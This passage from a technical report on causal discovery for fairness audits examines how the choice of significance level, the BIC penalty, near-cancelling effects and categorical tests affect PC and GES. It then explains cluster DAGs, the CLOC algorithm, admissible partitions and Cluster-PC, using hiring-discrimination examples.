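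Errors also accumulate across pairs. A graph over 45 variables has 990 pairs, so if all the variables were independent, the first round alone would produce about ten false rejections at α = 0.01. To prove that PC works in large samples, Kalisch and Bühlmann bound the probability of any mistake by the number of possible tests times the largest error probability of a single test. For a realistic dataset, this bound is usually too loose to be informative.

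### Two opposite errors with similar results

In the hiring graph, a threshold that is too lax and one that is too strict can both remove all the arrows.

If α is too high, PC can keep a false edge between gender and education. It then finds no collider and returns the same four undirected edges as when gender does influence education, which leaves eight possible DAGs. At α = 0.05 this happens in about one dataset in twenty.

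Now suppose α is too strict. Let the effect of education on the test score be 0.17 instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. The partial correlations between education and the score are then:

- 0.119 without conditioning
- 0.168 given gender
- 0.069 given hiring
- 0.118 given gender and hiring

Whether PC keeps the edge depends on the lowest value. Conditioning on hiring, which is an effect of the score, removes much of the score's variation and weakens its correlation with education. With 1,000 applicants and sample values equal to these, PC keeps the edge at α = 0.05, where the cut-off is 0.062, and recovers the true graph. At α = 0.01 the cut-off is 0.081, so PC deletes the edge even though the unconditional correlation is well above that cut-off.

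PC also removes the edge between education and hiring, because the two are independent given the test score. This leaves education with no edges. The remaining graph is A — T — H. The separating set of gender and hiring contains the score, so PC doesn't make the score a collider and leaves both edges undirected.

The background knowledge that nothing causes gender helps in both cases. It turns A — T — H into A → T → H, which is correct as far as gender is concerned. In the case with the false edge, it leaves two DAGs, and both wrongly include an effect of gender on education.

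Ghosh and colleagues describe the same loss of direction when the extra edge comes from a hidden common cause. They study Bayesian structure learning, which assigns a probability to every DAG. If the true graph is a collider X₁ → X₂ ← X₃, the correct DAG is the only member of its equivalence class, and the method gives both arrows high probability. If X₁ and X₃ also have a strong enough hidden common cause, graphs with an edge between them score better. Every pair of variables then has an edge, the six possible DAGs score equally well, and each true arrow appears in only half of them.

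An extra edge can also add directions. In another of their examples, X₁ has an undirected edge to a fourth variable, X₄. The false edge X₃ → X₁ creates a new collider, X₄ → X₁ ← X₃, which gives both edges a direction. Only the arrow from X₄ is correct. The number of arrows in a learned graph is therefore a poor guide to whether α was well chosen.

### The significance level implied by the BIC

One can convert the BIC penalty in GES into a significance level. Suppose GES considers adding X as a parent of Y, whose current parents are S. The new parent multiplies the residual variance of Y by 1 − r², where r is the partial correlation of X and Y given S. This improves the fit term of the BIC by −(n/2) ln(1 − r²), and the penalty for one more edge is (λ/2) ln n, where λ is 1 in the original BIC. (Nazaret and Blei write this multiplier as α, although it is not a significance level.) GES therefore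 gains from adding the edge if

−n ln(1 − r²) > λ ln n

If X and Y are independent given S, the left-hand side approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. The chance of adding the edge by mistake is then

α = 2(1 − Φ(√(λ ln n)))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Sample size | Implied α, λ = 1 | Smallest r, λ = 1 | Implied α, λ = 2 | Smallest r, λ = 2 |
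| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.0086 | 0.083 | 0.0002 | 0.117 |
| 5,000 | 0.0035 | 0.041 | 0.00004 | 0.058 |
| 48,842 | 0.0010 | 0.015 | 0.000003 | 0.021 |

With the original BIC, GES is about as strict on German credit as PC at α = 0.01. On Adult it is as strict as PC at α = 0.001. As with PC, these levels are error rates for a single comparison, not for the whole graph, because GES picks the best of many candidate edges at each step.

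Software often uses a heavier penalty. *Scaling up Greedy Causal Search for Continuous Variables* (Ramsey, 2015) describes the fast version of GES in TETRAD, a widely used program for causal discovery. Its penalty multiplier λ is 2 by default, a value Ramsey says was "chosen empirically". TETRAD's current manual page, *SEM BIC Score*, lists the same default. At λ = 2, the implied α on Adult is about three in a million.

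Ramsey's formula may be stricter still. It has 2p + 1 parameters for a variable with p parents, so the penalty for each new edge would be twice that in the table's λ = 2 columns. With 1,000 rows, a new edge would need a partial correlation of about 0.17. The formula in the current manual has one parameter per edge, which matches the table.

These defaults affect comparisons between fairness methods. Chikahara ran PC and CLOC at α = 0.01, but one of the competing methods used GES in TETRAD with its default settings. If those included a multiplier of 2, then in the simulated datasets GES needed a partial correlation of 0.058 to add an edge, while PC needed about 0.036 to keep one. Some of the difference in the methods' results could come from these different thresholds rather than from the algorithms or the use of clusters.

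Ghosh and colleagues derive the same condition for a Bayesian score as for the BIC with λ = 1. They also find that a false edge scores higher when it points towards the variable whose measured causes explain more of its variance. This could easily mislead a fairness audit. Suppose the region where applicants grew up influences both their nationality and the hiring decision, and nobody recorded the region. The decision has several measured causes and nationality has none, so an arrow from nationality to the decision scores higher than the reverse, which looks like direct discrimination.

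### Why no fixed α is right for every sample size

If α stays at 0.01, PC adds the false edge between gender and education in about 1% of datasets, however many rows they have. The probability of an error goes to zero only if α shrinks as the sample grows, but slowly enough that PC still detects real dependences.

For sparse graphs and Gaussian data, Kalisch and Bühlmann prove that PC finds the correct undirected graph in the limit with

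α_n = 2(1 − Φ(√n · c_n / 2))

Here c_n is the smallest nonzero partial correlation between any two variables given any conditioning set. The formula puts the cut-off about halfway between zero and c_n. *High dimensional sparse covariance estimation via directed acyclic graphs* (2009) uses the same α_n and notes that the consistency result covers the whole CPDAG, including the edge directions.

The difficulty is that nobody knows c_n before learning the graph, and α_n is extremely sensitive to it.

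| Smallest nonzero partial correlation | α_n at n = 1,000 | α_n at n = 5,000 | α_n at n = 48,842 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.0004 | about 10⁻²⁸ |
| 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.027 |

According to *Bayesian optimization of the PC algorithm for learning Gaussian Bayesian networks* (2018), users typically set α to 0.05 or less. With 1,000 rows of data, the formula gives a higher value in both rows of the table. An α of 0.75 would remove hardly any edges, which means that 1,000 rows of data are too few to find effects that small.

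If the number of variables is fixed, Kalisch and Bühlmann show that α_n does not need to depend on c_n and can be set to 2(1 − Φ(D√(n/ln n))) for any positive constant D. This ensures consistency as n grows but gives little help in choosing α for a real dataset, because the choice of D changes α greatly. At n = 1,000, D = 0.1 gives α = 0.23 and D = 0.3 gives α = 0.0003. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* notes that consistency means only that some suitable sequence of significance levels exists.

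The BIC has an advantage here because its implied α shrinks automatically as n grows. Its cut-off of roughly √(ln n / n) also goes to zero, so GES will detect any fixed dependence given enough data. An analyst could also use the BIC's implied α in PC, which is about 0.009 for German credit and 0.001 for Adult. This is a reasonable default, but the smallest important effect may still fall below the cut-off.

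### Effects that almost cancel

Because c_n covers every conditioning set, it can be tiny even if all the direct effects are large. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) illustrate this in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* with three ordered variables, each directly affecting those after it. Suppose these are gender, test score and hiring, all Gaussian with a noise variance of 1. If a is the effect of gender on the score, b the direct effect of gender on hiring, and c the effect of the score on hiring, then gender and the score are independent given hiring whenever a = bc.

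a and bc are unlikely to be exactly equal, but in a finite sample PC can delete the edge between gender and the score even when they are only close. Suppose a = 0.35, b = 0.5 and c = 0.6, so that bc = 0.3. Gender and the score then have a correlation of 0.33, but their partial correlation given hiring is only 0.037. With 1,000 applicants and α = 0.01, PC deletes the edge in about 92% of samples. With 48,842 applicants, it would almost never do so.

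After this deletion, the graph is A — H — T, and hiring is not a collider. Since nothing causes gender, the only remaining DAG is A → H → T, in which the hiring decision influences the test score and the whole effect of gender on hiring is direct. An auditor who knows that the test took place before the decision would notice the error, because this DAG contradicts that order.

Uhler and colleagues call a distribution λ-strong-faithful if every partial correlation that the graph doesn't force to be zero exceeds λ in absolute value. (This λ is unrelated to the BIC multiplier.) They generated random DAGs, drew the effects uniformly between −1 and 1, and counted how often the condition failed. For ten variables with an average of two neighbours each, the condition failed in nearly all cases at λ = 0.1, about 90% at 0.01, and about 70% at 0.001. The cut-offs in the first table, at α = 0.01, are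 0.081 for German credit and 0.012 for Adult. So even with Adult's sample size, most such graphs would have at least one dependence that PC could easily miss.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic. Some of the simulated effects are close to zero, and missing a negligible effect may not matter in an audit. The condition also covers more tests than PC performs, but restricting it to the tests that decide whether PC keeps the true edges lowered the failure rates only slightly. Requiring every effect to be at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in size helped in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones.

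In one of their graphs, the first variable influences each of several others, and these all influence the last one. This resembles a typical fairness problem, where gender might influence many features that an employer then uses. With p variables, the condition fails in at least a share 1 − (1 − λ)^m of cases, where m = (p − 2)(2^(p−3) + 1). For eight intermediate features and λ = 0.01, this is more than 99.99%. Larger effects hardly reduce the failure rate, because the many paths between the first and last variables can cancel in many ways.

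Knowing the causal order avoids much of the problem. Uhler and colleagues point out that in the three-variable example, one would then only need to test whether each of the three direct effects is zero. The test for the edge between gender and the score would not need to condition on hiring. Fairness datasets often come with at least a partial causal order, since gender precedes education, which precedes the job application.

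### Binary and categorical variables

For two binary variables, such as gender and a hiring decision, it hardly matters that the data are not Gaussian when there is no conditioning set, because zero correlation still means independence. With a conditioning set, the Fisher z test can reject conditional independence when it holds, or fail to reject it when it doesn't.

It can miss a dependence that changes sign. Suppose a firm has two equally large departments with these hiring rates:

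| | Share of applicants who are men | Hiring rate, men | Hiring rate, women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department 1 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Department 2 | 30% | 10% | 30% |

Overall, the firm hires 52% of men and 36% of women. One department favors men by 20 percentage points and the other favors women by 20, and the two gaps cancel exactly in the partial correlation given department. PC with the Fisher z test therefore usually deletes the edge between gender and hiring, leaving department as the only link between them. An auditor who considers department choice admissible would then clear the firm, even though gender directly affects every applicant's chances.

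Fisher z can also find a dependence where none exists. Suppose half of all applicants have a degree, half have a driving licence, and the two are independent. Applicants with both have an 80% chance of an interview and, independently, an 80% chance of a place on a training course. For everyone else, both chances are 20%. Interviews and training places are therefore independent given the degree and the licence. But a linear regression can't represent the requirement to have both, so a partial correlation of 0.12 remains. With 1,000 applicants and α = 0.01, PC will usually keep a false edge between interviews and training places, and a larger sample makes this error more likely.

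Fisher z also requires numeric values, so variables with more than two unordered categories, such as country or marital status, must be given an arbitrary numbering. Changing the numbering can change which edges PC keeps. Chikahara used Fisher z for both PC and CLOC, even though many of the simulated variables were binary and the Adult dataset includes marital status and native country.

For categorical data, the standard alternatives are the G² test and the very similar chi-squared test. They compare the observed count in each cell of a table with the count that conditional independence would predict:

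G² = 2 Σ O ln(O/E)

where O is the observed count and E the expected one. G² tests X and Y separately for each combination of values in S and adds up the results. It would easily detect the opposite gaps in the two departments. If 1,000 applicants match the table exactly, G² is about 44, and the cut-off at α = 0.01 is 9.2.

This flexibility reduces the test's power. If X and Y are binary, the test has one degree of freedom for each combination of values in S, so five binary conditioning variables give it 32. In a sample of 1,000 at α = 0.01, G² detects a dependence equivalent to a correlation of 0.12 about 89% of the time without conditioning variables, but only about 24% of the time with five binary ones. Since PC deletes an edge the first time a test fails to reject independence, G² tends to produce graphs with too few edges when the conditioning sets are large. Five features with four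 categories each have 1,024 combinations of values, more than the number of people in German credit.

G² also requires the analyst to split continuous variables into categories, which discards information. In the original numerical hiring example, education and hiring are independent given the exact test score. If the analyst records only whether the score is above the median, education and hiring still have a correlation of about 0.28 within each half, so PC will keep a false edge between them.

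### Flexible tests and their limits

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no useful conditional independence test works for every kind of continuous data. If a test rejects with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which the variables are conditionally independent, it also rejects with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which they are conditionally dependent. Such a test is no better at finding dependences than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α.

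For example, the distant decimal places of a continuous conditioning variable could encode the exact value of X. X and Y would then be independent given that variable, but no finite sample could reveal this. Unconditional independence tests don't have this difficulty, because randomly shuffling one variable shows what the data would look like under independence. The theorem also doesn't apply when the conditioning variable has only a few categories, because one can test independence within each category.

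Every useful test with continuous conditioning variables therefore depends on assumptions. Fisher z assumes that the data are jointly Gaussian. A mild extension replaces ordinary correlations with rank correlations. Colombo and Maathuis cite a proof that PC using rank correlations remains consistent for Gaussian copulas, distributions that become jointly Gaussian after a suitable increasing transformation of each variable. This would help with skewed incomes, but not with binary attributes.

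Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure (GCM). The analyst regresses X on S and Y on S with any method, including nonlinear ones, and tests whether the residuals are correlated. The false-positive rate is approximately right if the regressions are accurate enough, which requires the product of their mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. In the example with the degree and the driving licence, a regression that allows for interactions would remove the false dependence. In the example with the two departments, GCM would still fail to detect the discrimination, because it too averages over departments.

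Testing the residuals for any dependence, not just correlation, would introduce a different error. In an example from Shah and Peters, X and Y are independent given Z, but both vary more when Z is far from zero. Test scores and salaries could behave this way if both vary more among experienced applicants. The residuals are then uncorrelated but dependent, so the test would wrongly reject conditional independence.

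Kernel tests, such as the kernel conditional independence (KCI) test, compare flexible functions of the variables and can detect many kinds of nonlinear dependence. Shah and Peters note that KCI is only known to control false positives pointwise, meaning that the false positive rate approaches α for each distribution as the sample grows, but no single sample size brings it close to α for every distribution.

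Kernel tests are also slow. A standard implementation uses matrices with a row and a column for every observation. For Adult, one such matrix has 2.4 billion entries and takes about 19 gigabytes. The time needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of the sample size, so inverting this one takes over 100,000 times as long as inverting the one for German credit, and PC may run thousands of tests. GES with kernel-based scores is slow too. *causal-learn Tutorial 08*, a guide to a Python package, gives a running time of 5 to 15 minutes or more for just 2,500 rows.

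Using a random subset of the rows makes kernel tests computationally feasible, but it loses much of the benefit of a large dataset. Even for Fisher z on Gaussian data, cutting the sample from 48,842 rows to 2,000 raises the smallest detectable partial correlation at α = 0.01 from 0.012 to 0.058.

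## Learning a graph over clusters of variables

A graph over 45 variables has 990 pairs to test. Sorting the variables into 15 clusters of three reduces this to 105 pairs of clusters. The smaller graph is often enough detail for an audit. For example, it may matter whether gender influences the medical results, but not which of the three. But learning this graph requires a new algorithm, because PC can return false arrows when the nodes are clusters.

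### Cluster DAGs and admissible partitions

A cluster DAG is a causal graph whose nodes are groups of variables that the user chooses. An arrow runs from one cluster to another if at least one variable in the first directly causes at least one variable in the second. The graph leaves out arrows inside clusters. In Chikahara's hiring example, gender and nationality form one cluster, two physical test scores a second and two medical results a third, while education is a cluster of its own.

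The clusters must not form a directed cycle. A partition that meets this condition is called admissible, a term unrelated to admissible features. Clusters can form a cycle even when the variables do not. For the Adult dataset, Chikahara puts education and native country in one cluster. Suppose the analyst also puts gender and race in another. If gender influences education, and native country influences which race people report, then each cluster points to the other and the partition is inadmissible.

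### Why PC fails on clusters

Anand and colleagues show that standard PC fails when each cluster is treated as a single variable with several components, because clusters can have a pattern of independences that single variables cannot.

Suppose a graph has only three nodes, X, Y and Z, and X and Y each share an edge with Z but not with each other. If all three are single variables, conditioning on Z always changes whether X and Y are independent. If Z is a cluster, X and Y can be independent both with and without conditioning on Z.

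For example, suppose gender affects a physical test score, a language test score affects an interview rating, and there are no other effects. The two scores form one cluster, so the cluster DAG is gender → tests → rating. No path connects gender and the rating, so they are independent, both unconditionally and given the two scores. PC deletes the edge between them in its first round and stores the empty set as their separating set. Because the tests are not in that set, PC makes them a collider, giving gender → tests ← rating. The second arrow is backwards, so the graph wrongly implies that the interview rating influences the test scores.

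Anand and colleagues show that PC can still direct edges wrongly if it declares a collider only when X and Y are dependent given Z. Suppose the example has no interview, education also affects the physical score, and an applicant's first language affects the language score. The stricter rule correctly finds gender → tests ← education. But PC treats every other triple as a non-collider, so it directs the remaining edge away from the tests, which wrongly implies that test scores influence an applicant's first language.

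### Three independence arcs

In an ordinary DAG, the arrows show both causes and independences. In the cluster graphs of Anand and colleagues, arrows show only causes, and a new symbol, the independence arc, shows the independences in each triple X — Z — Y. Choosing the arc starts with a set S of clusters that makes X and Y independent.

| Independence arc | Pattern | Is Z a collider? |
| --- | --- | --- |
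| Marginally connecting | S contains Z, and X and Y become dependent without it | No |
| Conditionally connecting | S does not contain Z, and adding Z makes X and Y dependent | Yes |
| Never connecting | S does not contain Z, and adding Z leaves X and Y independent | Cannot tell |

If X and Y share an edge, the arc describes how the triple would behave without that edge.

The first row holds because of admissibility. If arrows enter Z from both X and Y, no arrow can run from Z back to either of them, so any path from X to Y through Z has arrows pointing into Z at both ends. The path must then contain a collider inside Z, which blocks it unless one conditions on the collider. X and Y therefore cannot be dependent through Z without conditioning, but a marginally connecting arc requires that dependence.

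For the second row, conditioning on all of Z opens a path only if every Z variable on the path is a collider. Two neighbouring variables on a path cannot both be colliders, because the arrow between them points at only one. The path must therefore go through a single variable in Z, with arrows into it from both X and Y.

In the earlier examples, gender → test score → hired has a marginally connecting arc, gender → test score ← education has a conditionally connecting one, and gender → tests → rating has a never-connecting one. A never-connecting arc can also arise when a path does run through the cluster. Suppose gender affects a physical score, and the firm calculates an overall score from the physical score and bonus points for education:

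gender → physical score → overall score ← education

The physical score and the overall score form a cluster. The collider at the overall score blocks the path between gender and education when we condition on nothing, and the physical score blocks it when we condition on the whole cluster. Gender and education are therefore independent in both cases, even though the cluster is a collider.

### Separation and connection marks

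Arcs describe three clusters at a time, which can be misleading on longer paths. Suppose gender affects a physical score, which affects a rating of the applicant's strength. Separately, a language score affects a rating of communication, which affects whether the firm offers a customer service job. The scores form one cluster and the ratings another:

gender → scores → ratings → job offered

No path between variables connects gender and the job, even though both triples on this path have marginally connecting arcs, which together suggest that the two are dependent. A separation mark on each arc records this exception, with the job marked on the first arc and gender on the second.

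A connection mark records the opposite exception, a dependence that the arcs do not imply. Suppose the firm uses the overall score to shortlist applicants. Being shortlisted is an effect of the collider inside the tests cluster, so conditioning on it but not on the scores makes gender and education dependent. The never-connecting arc at the tests therefore gets a connection mark labelled with the shortlist.

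These symbols matter for fairness because a directed path between clusters does not always represent an effect. In the example above, gender has no effect on the job offered, even though a directed path connects them. An auditor who looked only at the arrows could report indirect discrimination where there is none. Anand and colleagues call a directed path "true" only if all its arcs are marginally connecting and have no separation marks.

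Two cluster DAGs over the same partition imply the same independences between clusters exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same arcs and marks. A cluster CPDAG represents all the cluster DAGs in one such equivalence class, just as an ordinary CPDAG does for DAGs.

### How CLOC learns the graph

CLOC (Causal Learning Over Clusters) is Anand and colleagues' algorithm for learning a cluster CPDAG. It needs a partition and a way to test independence between clusters.

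1. Draw a line between every pair of clusters. Delete a line if some set of other clusters makes the pair independent, and store that set.
2. For each triple X — Z — Y with no edge between X and Y, check whether the stored set contains Z. If it does, draw a marginally connecting arc. If it does not, add Z to the set and test X and Y again. If they are now dependent, draw a conditionally connecting arc and direct X → Z ← Y. Otherwise, draw a never-connecting arc.
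3. Run further tests to place the separation and connection marks.
4. Apply five orientation rules until none of them directs another edge.

The extra test in step 2 is the main difference from PC, which would declare a collider without it. Rules 1 to 3 are Meek's rules, in the same order as for PC. Rule 2, which prevents cycles, is unchanged. Rules 1 and 3 rely on some node being a non-collider, so CLOC applies them only if the triple around that node has a marginally connecting arc. In the other two rules, X and Y share no edge:

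- **Rule 4.** Given X → Z → Y, any edge between W and Z, and X — W — Y with a marginally connecting arc, direct W → Y.
- **Rule 5.** If X, Z and Y have a connection mark that names W, and W shares an edge with Z but not with X or Y, direct Z → W.

Rule 4 applies only after rule 5 or background knowledge has directed an edge. Rule 5 is new, and it works because a cluster named in a connection mark must contain an effect of a collider inside Z.

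The four clusters in the shortlist example are gender, tests, education and shortlist. If the independence test results are correct, CLOC deletes the edge between gender and education in the first round, then deletes the edges between each of them and the shortlist when it conditions on the tests cluster. The three remaining edges all connect to the tests. The triple of gender, tests and education gets a never-connecting arc with a connection mark for the shortlist, so rule 5 directs tests → shortlist. The other two edges stay undirected. If we know that nothing causes gender, we can direct gender → tests, but the edge between education and the tests could still point either way.

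PC would have correctly found gender → tests ← education in this case, but only by luck, because it returns the same collider for any never-connecting triple.

### What CLOC guarantees

Anand and colleagues prove that CLOC returns the correct cluster CPDAG if every independence test is correct, there are no hidden common causes, the partition is admissible, and the distribution is faithful at the level of clusters. Cluster-level faithfulness means that two clusters are independent given others only if the arcs and marks imply it. If every cluster contains a single variable, CLOC reduces to PC. This is the case for one of Chikahara's three real datasets, OULAD, which contains records of university students.

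The guarantee covers only what can be inferred from independences between whole clusters, which is sometimes less than PC would learn from the same data. Suppose a physical score and a language score are independent, both influence hiring, and gender affects the physical score. Over single variables, PC finds the collider at hiring and directs both arrows into it. If the two scores form a cluster, the collider disappears because both of its parents are in that cluster. The graph then has one undirected edge between gender and the cluster and another between the cluster and hiring. Anand and colleagues give a similar example and acknowledge the trade-off.

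An analyst could instead run PC over the variables and then group them in the resulting graph, which would keep these arrows. But this requires every test that clustering was supposed to avoid. The grouped graph also represents something different from the cluster CPDAG, since it can contain arrows where the CPDAG has undirected edges.

### How many tests clustering saves

Clustering saves work mainly by reducing the number of possible conditioning sets. With 15 clusters, each pair has 13 other clusters to condition on, which gives 8,192 possible sets. With 45 variables, each pair has 43 others, which gives about 8.8 trillion. For sets of size two alone, there are 78 per pair of clusters and 903 per pair of variables.

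Clustering reduces the number of pairs from 990 to 105, but this saves less testing than it seems to. If the software compares two clusters by testing every pair of variables between them, the 105 pairs of clusters involve 945 pairs of variables, and the other 45 pairs lie inside clusters. The software can stop comparing two clusters at the first dependence it finds, but it has to run all nine tests before treating them as independent.

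Chikahara gives the worst-case complexity of CLOC as O(d² 2^p (d + p²)), where d is the number of clusters and p is the largest number of neighbours of any cluster. The bound for PC lacks the factor (d + p²). The table ignores constants, so it gives only orders of magnitude.

| Largest number of neighbours | CLOC, 15 clusters | PC, 45 variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 43,200 | 16,200 |
| 6 | 734,400 | 129,600 |
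| Every other node | 7.8 × 10⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

By these formulas, CLOC has no advantage in a sparse graph if p is the same for clusters and variables. p may well be larger for clusters, because a cluster has the neighbours of all its members. For example, three variables with three different neighbours each could form a cluster with nine neighbours. CLOC has a clear advantage in dense graphs, where the number of conditioning sets for PC becomes very large. In the simulations by Anand and colleagues and by Chikahara, though, CLOC was faster than PC on the larger graphs.

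### What α means between clusters

Two clusters are independent if the variables in one, taken together, carry no information about the variables in the other. The ordinary Fisher z test compares only two variables at a time, so Anand and colleagues' implementation tests each variable in one cluster against each variable in the other and stops as soon as it finds a dependence. They describe no correction for the number of tests. Chikahara uses Fisher z at α = 0.01 and does not explain how it applies to groups of variables, but the pairwise method seems most likely.

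With two clusters of three variables, there are nine tests. If the clusters are unrelated and the tests are independent of each other, the chance that at least one test wrongly rejects independence at α = 0.01 is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%. Correlation between the tests usually reduces this figure. The rate rises with cluster size, from 1% for two single variables to about 3% for a single variable and a cluster of three, and about 30% for two clusters of six.

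If 15 such clusters were all unrelated, about nine false edges would survive the first round, compared with about ten for the 45 single variables. The counts are similar, but nine false edges out of 105 possible edges distort a graph much more than ten out of 990. Later rounds may remove some of these false edges.

False rejections are also a problem in step 2 of CLOC. If X and Y are independent given Z but the test wrongly finds a dependence, CLOC replaces a never-connecting arc with a conditionally connecting one and directs both edges into Z. If the test misses a real dependence, the edges stay undirected. Too high an α can therefore produce false arrows at this step, whereas too low an α loses true ones.

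The simplest correction is to divide α by the number of pairs, which is the Bonferroni method. For nine pairs, each test then uses α = 0.0011. The alternative is a joint test based on canonical correlations. The first canonical correlation ρ₁ is the largest correlation between any weighted sum of the variables in one cluster and any weighted sum of those in the other. The later ones measure what remains. For a conditional test, one first regresses both clusters on the conditioning variables and uses the residuals. Wilks' lambda combines the canonical correlations into one number:

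Λ = (1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²)(1 − ρ₃²) …

If the clusters contain a and b variables, and the data are Gaussian and the clusters independent given S, then

−(n − |S| − (a + b + 3)/2) ln Λ

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with ab degrees of freedom. Here |S| counts the conditioning variables, not the clusters. The joint test has an error rate of α for the whole pair of clusters, whatever their size.

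However, a joint test can miss a strong link that a test of the two linked variables alone would detect. A link between one variable from each cluster adds about as much to the test statistic in either test. But the cut-off at α = 0.01 rises from 6.6 for one degree of freedom to 21.7 for nine, to allow for chance correlations among the other pairs.

The table below compares the three methods for 1,000 applicants and two clusters of three Gaussian variables, with no conditioning variables and no correlation within either cluster.

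| Method | False dependence | Detects one correlation of 0.10 | Detects nine correlations of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine tests at α = 0.01 | 8.6% | 74% | 79% |
| Nine tests at α = 0.0011 | 1% | 47% | 35% |
| Joint test at α = 0.01 | 1% | 33% | 83% |

The uncorrected tests detect many links, but partly because they reject independence too easily. Which of the other two is better depends on whether the analyst expects one strong link or many weak ones. In an audit, one strong link may matter more. If gender affects only one of three medical results and the firm hires on that result, an auditor who misses the link could clear the firm.

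Samad, Zhang and Ribeiro (2026), in *GO-Based Clustering for Learning Cluster-Level Causal Gene Regulatory Networks*, use CLOC with a test that falls between these methods, the multivariate form of Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure, with random forests for the regressions. The test finds the pair of variables whose residuals are most strongly related and simulates how large this maximum would be under independence. Like the Bonferroni method, this avoids diluting a strong link, and it also accounts for the correlation between tests. Samad and colleagues use α = 0.05, which applies to the clusters as a whole. If Chikahara did test pairs of variables without a correction, the 0.01 in that paper is not necessarily stricter, because for two clusters of three variables it would allow a false dependence up to 9% of the time.

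All these tests can miss a dependence that appears only when several variables are considered together. Suppose gender and nationality are independent and each divides the applicants in half. A firm hires 60% of native men and of foreign women, but only 20% of foreign men and of native women. It therefore hires 40% each of men, women, natives and foreigners, so hiring is uncorrelated with gender and with nationality. PC deletes both edges, and so does CLOC with pairwise tests. Wilks' lambda also misses the dependence because it relies on correlations.

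A G² test that treats the four combinations of gender and nationality as four categories would detect the discrimination. With 1,000 applicants who match these rates exactly, G² is about 173, and the cut-off at α = 0.01 is 11.3. Putting sensitive attributes in one cluster can therefore reveal discrimination that PC cannot detect over single variables, but only if the test examines their combinations.

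### Where partitions come from

CLOC takes the partition as given. Samad and colleagues point out that checking whether the partition is admissible would require knowing the arrows between variables, which clustering is meant to avoid learning.

Samad and colleagues' experiments suggest that sensible groupings often produce cycles between clusters. They took 35 subnetworks of 50 to 1,000 genes from a known network of *E. coli*, removed its feedback loops, and partitioned the genes in several ways. Three standard methods, which group genes by similarity of function, produced cycles in 65.3% to 82.3% of 288 comparisons. Their own method uses a database of which biological processes regulate which others, and merges any clusters that form a cycle in it. It still produced cycles in 18.1% of cases because the database is incomplete. Random groups of the same sizes as this method's produced cycles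 in 80.9%.

They also ran CLOC with perfect answers to every independence question, computed from the true graph. With their own partitions, CLOC reversed 0.2% of the directed edges in the true cluster graph. With partitions from the other three methods, it reversed between 10.0% and 11.4%. Their partitions were safer but less detailed, with the largest cluster containing 71% of the genes on average.

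Personnel files are much smaller than gene networks, so these percentages do not carry over directly. But the obvious approach for an auditor is to group features by topic, which resembles grouping genes by function. Grouping them by time is safer. If each cluster belongs to a single period that no other cluster shares, such as birth, schooling, application or decision, then arrows between clusters can only run forwards in time and cannot form a cycle. Chikahara notes that such tiers are one practical way to find an admissible partition, although a partition is admissible as long as some order exists, even if the analyst doesn't know it.

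Another approach is to allow cycles between clusters. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Devijver and colleagues, 2025) extends d-separation and the rules for computing the effects of interventions to arbitrary partitions. These results help an analyst who already has a cluster graph, but do not show how to learn one. Anand and colleagues explain that learning is difficult because rules 2, 3 and 4 depend on the absence of cycles and are no longer valid when the clusters form one, although arcs and marks can still represent the independences.

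Some methods try to learn the partition as well. *From Local to Cluster* (Li, 2026) proposes deriving clusters from the causal relationships around each variable, even with hidden common causes. Each cluster then needs at most three representatives: one for its outgoing arrows, one for its incoming arrows and one for its hidden common causes with other clusters. However, Li describes the reduction to representatives starting from a given partition, and the preceding stage finds each variable's neighbours without grouping them. I therefore cannot tell how the method would choose clusters for a personnel file.

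### Hidden common causes between clusters

Causal sufficiency is no more realistic for clusters than for single variables, and without it, even a conditionally connecting arc does not prove that a cluster is a collider. Suppose a cluster contains an applicant's physical score, language score and interview rating. The physical score affects the applicant's posting, and the language score affects their salary. The interview rating affects neither, but it shares one unrecorded cause with the posting and another with the salary.

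The posting and the salary are independent, but they become dependent given the cluster because the interview rating is a collider between the two hidden causes. CLOC therefore directs both edges into the cluster, as if the posting and the salary influenced the test results, when in fact the test results influence both.

Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues extend the theory to this case in *Causal Discovery over Clusters of Variables in Non-Markovian Systems*. They add a fourth arc, "always connecting", for triples whose outer clusters remain dependent whether or not one conditions on the middle cluster. Their algorithm, LC-CLOC, returns a cluster version of the partial ancestral graph that FCI produces. They prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that whatever it determines about an edge is right if the test results are correct.

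The extension to hidden causes loses a great deal of information, because arcs then generally give no information about the direction of edges unless the middle cluster is a single variable. An auditor who suspects hidden causes therefore has good reason to keep the most important features, such as a disputed test score, each in its own cluster.

### Using a cluster DAG to guide a variable-level search

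*Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (Ruiz de Vargas, Padh and Kilbertus, 2025) reverses the procedure. Its algorithm, Cluster-PC, assumes the analyst already knows the cluster DAG and uses it to learn the graph over individual variables.

Before running any tests, Cluster-PC deletes every edge between variables whose clusters are not adjacent and directs every edge between adjacent clusters. It then works through the clusters in causal order, which reduces the number of conditioning sets. If the cluster DAG is C₁ → C₂, testing two variables in C₁ never requires conditioning on variables in C₂. The result is an MPDAG, a CPDAG in which background knowledge has directed further edges. If the test results are correct, running PC first and adding the background knowledge afterwards gives the same graph.

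With finite samples, using the knowledge earlier makes a difference. In simulations on 12,600 random graphs, Cluster-PC ran 5,991 tests on average and PC ran 10,170. Cluster-PC recovered 58.7% of the true arrows, compared with 33.9% for PC, although the cluster DAG supplied many of these directions in advance. Ignoring direction, 74.9% of Cluster-PC's edges were correct, slightly below PC's 79.8%. A related algorithm, Cluster-FCI, allows hidden common causes.

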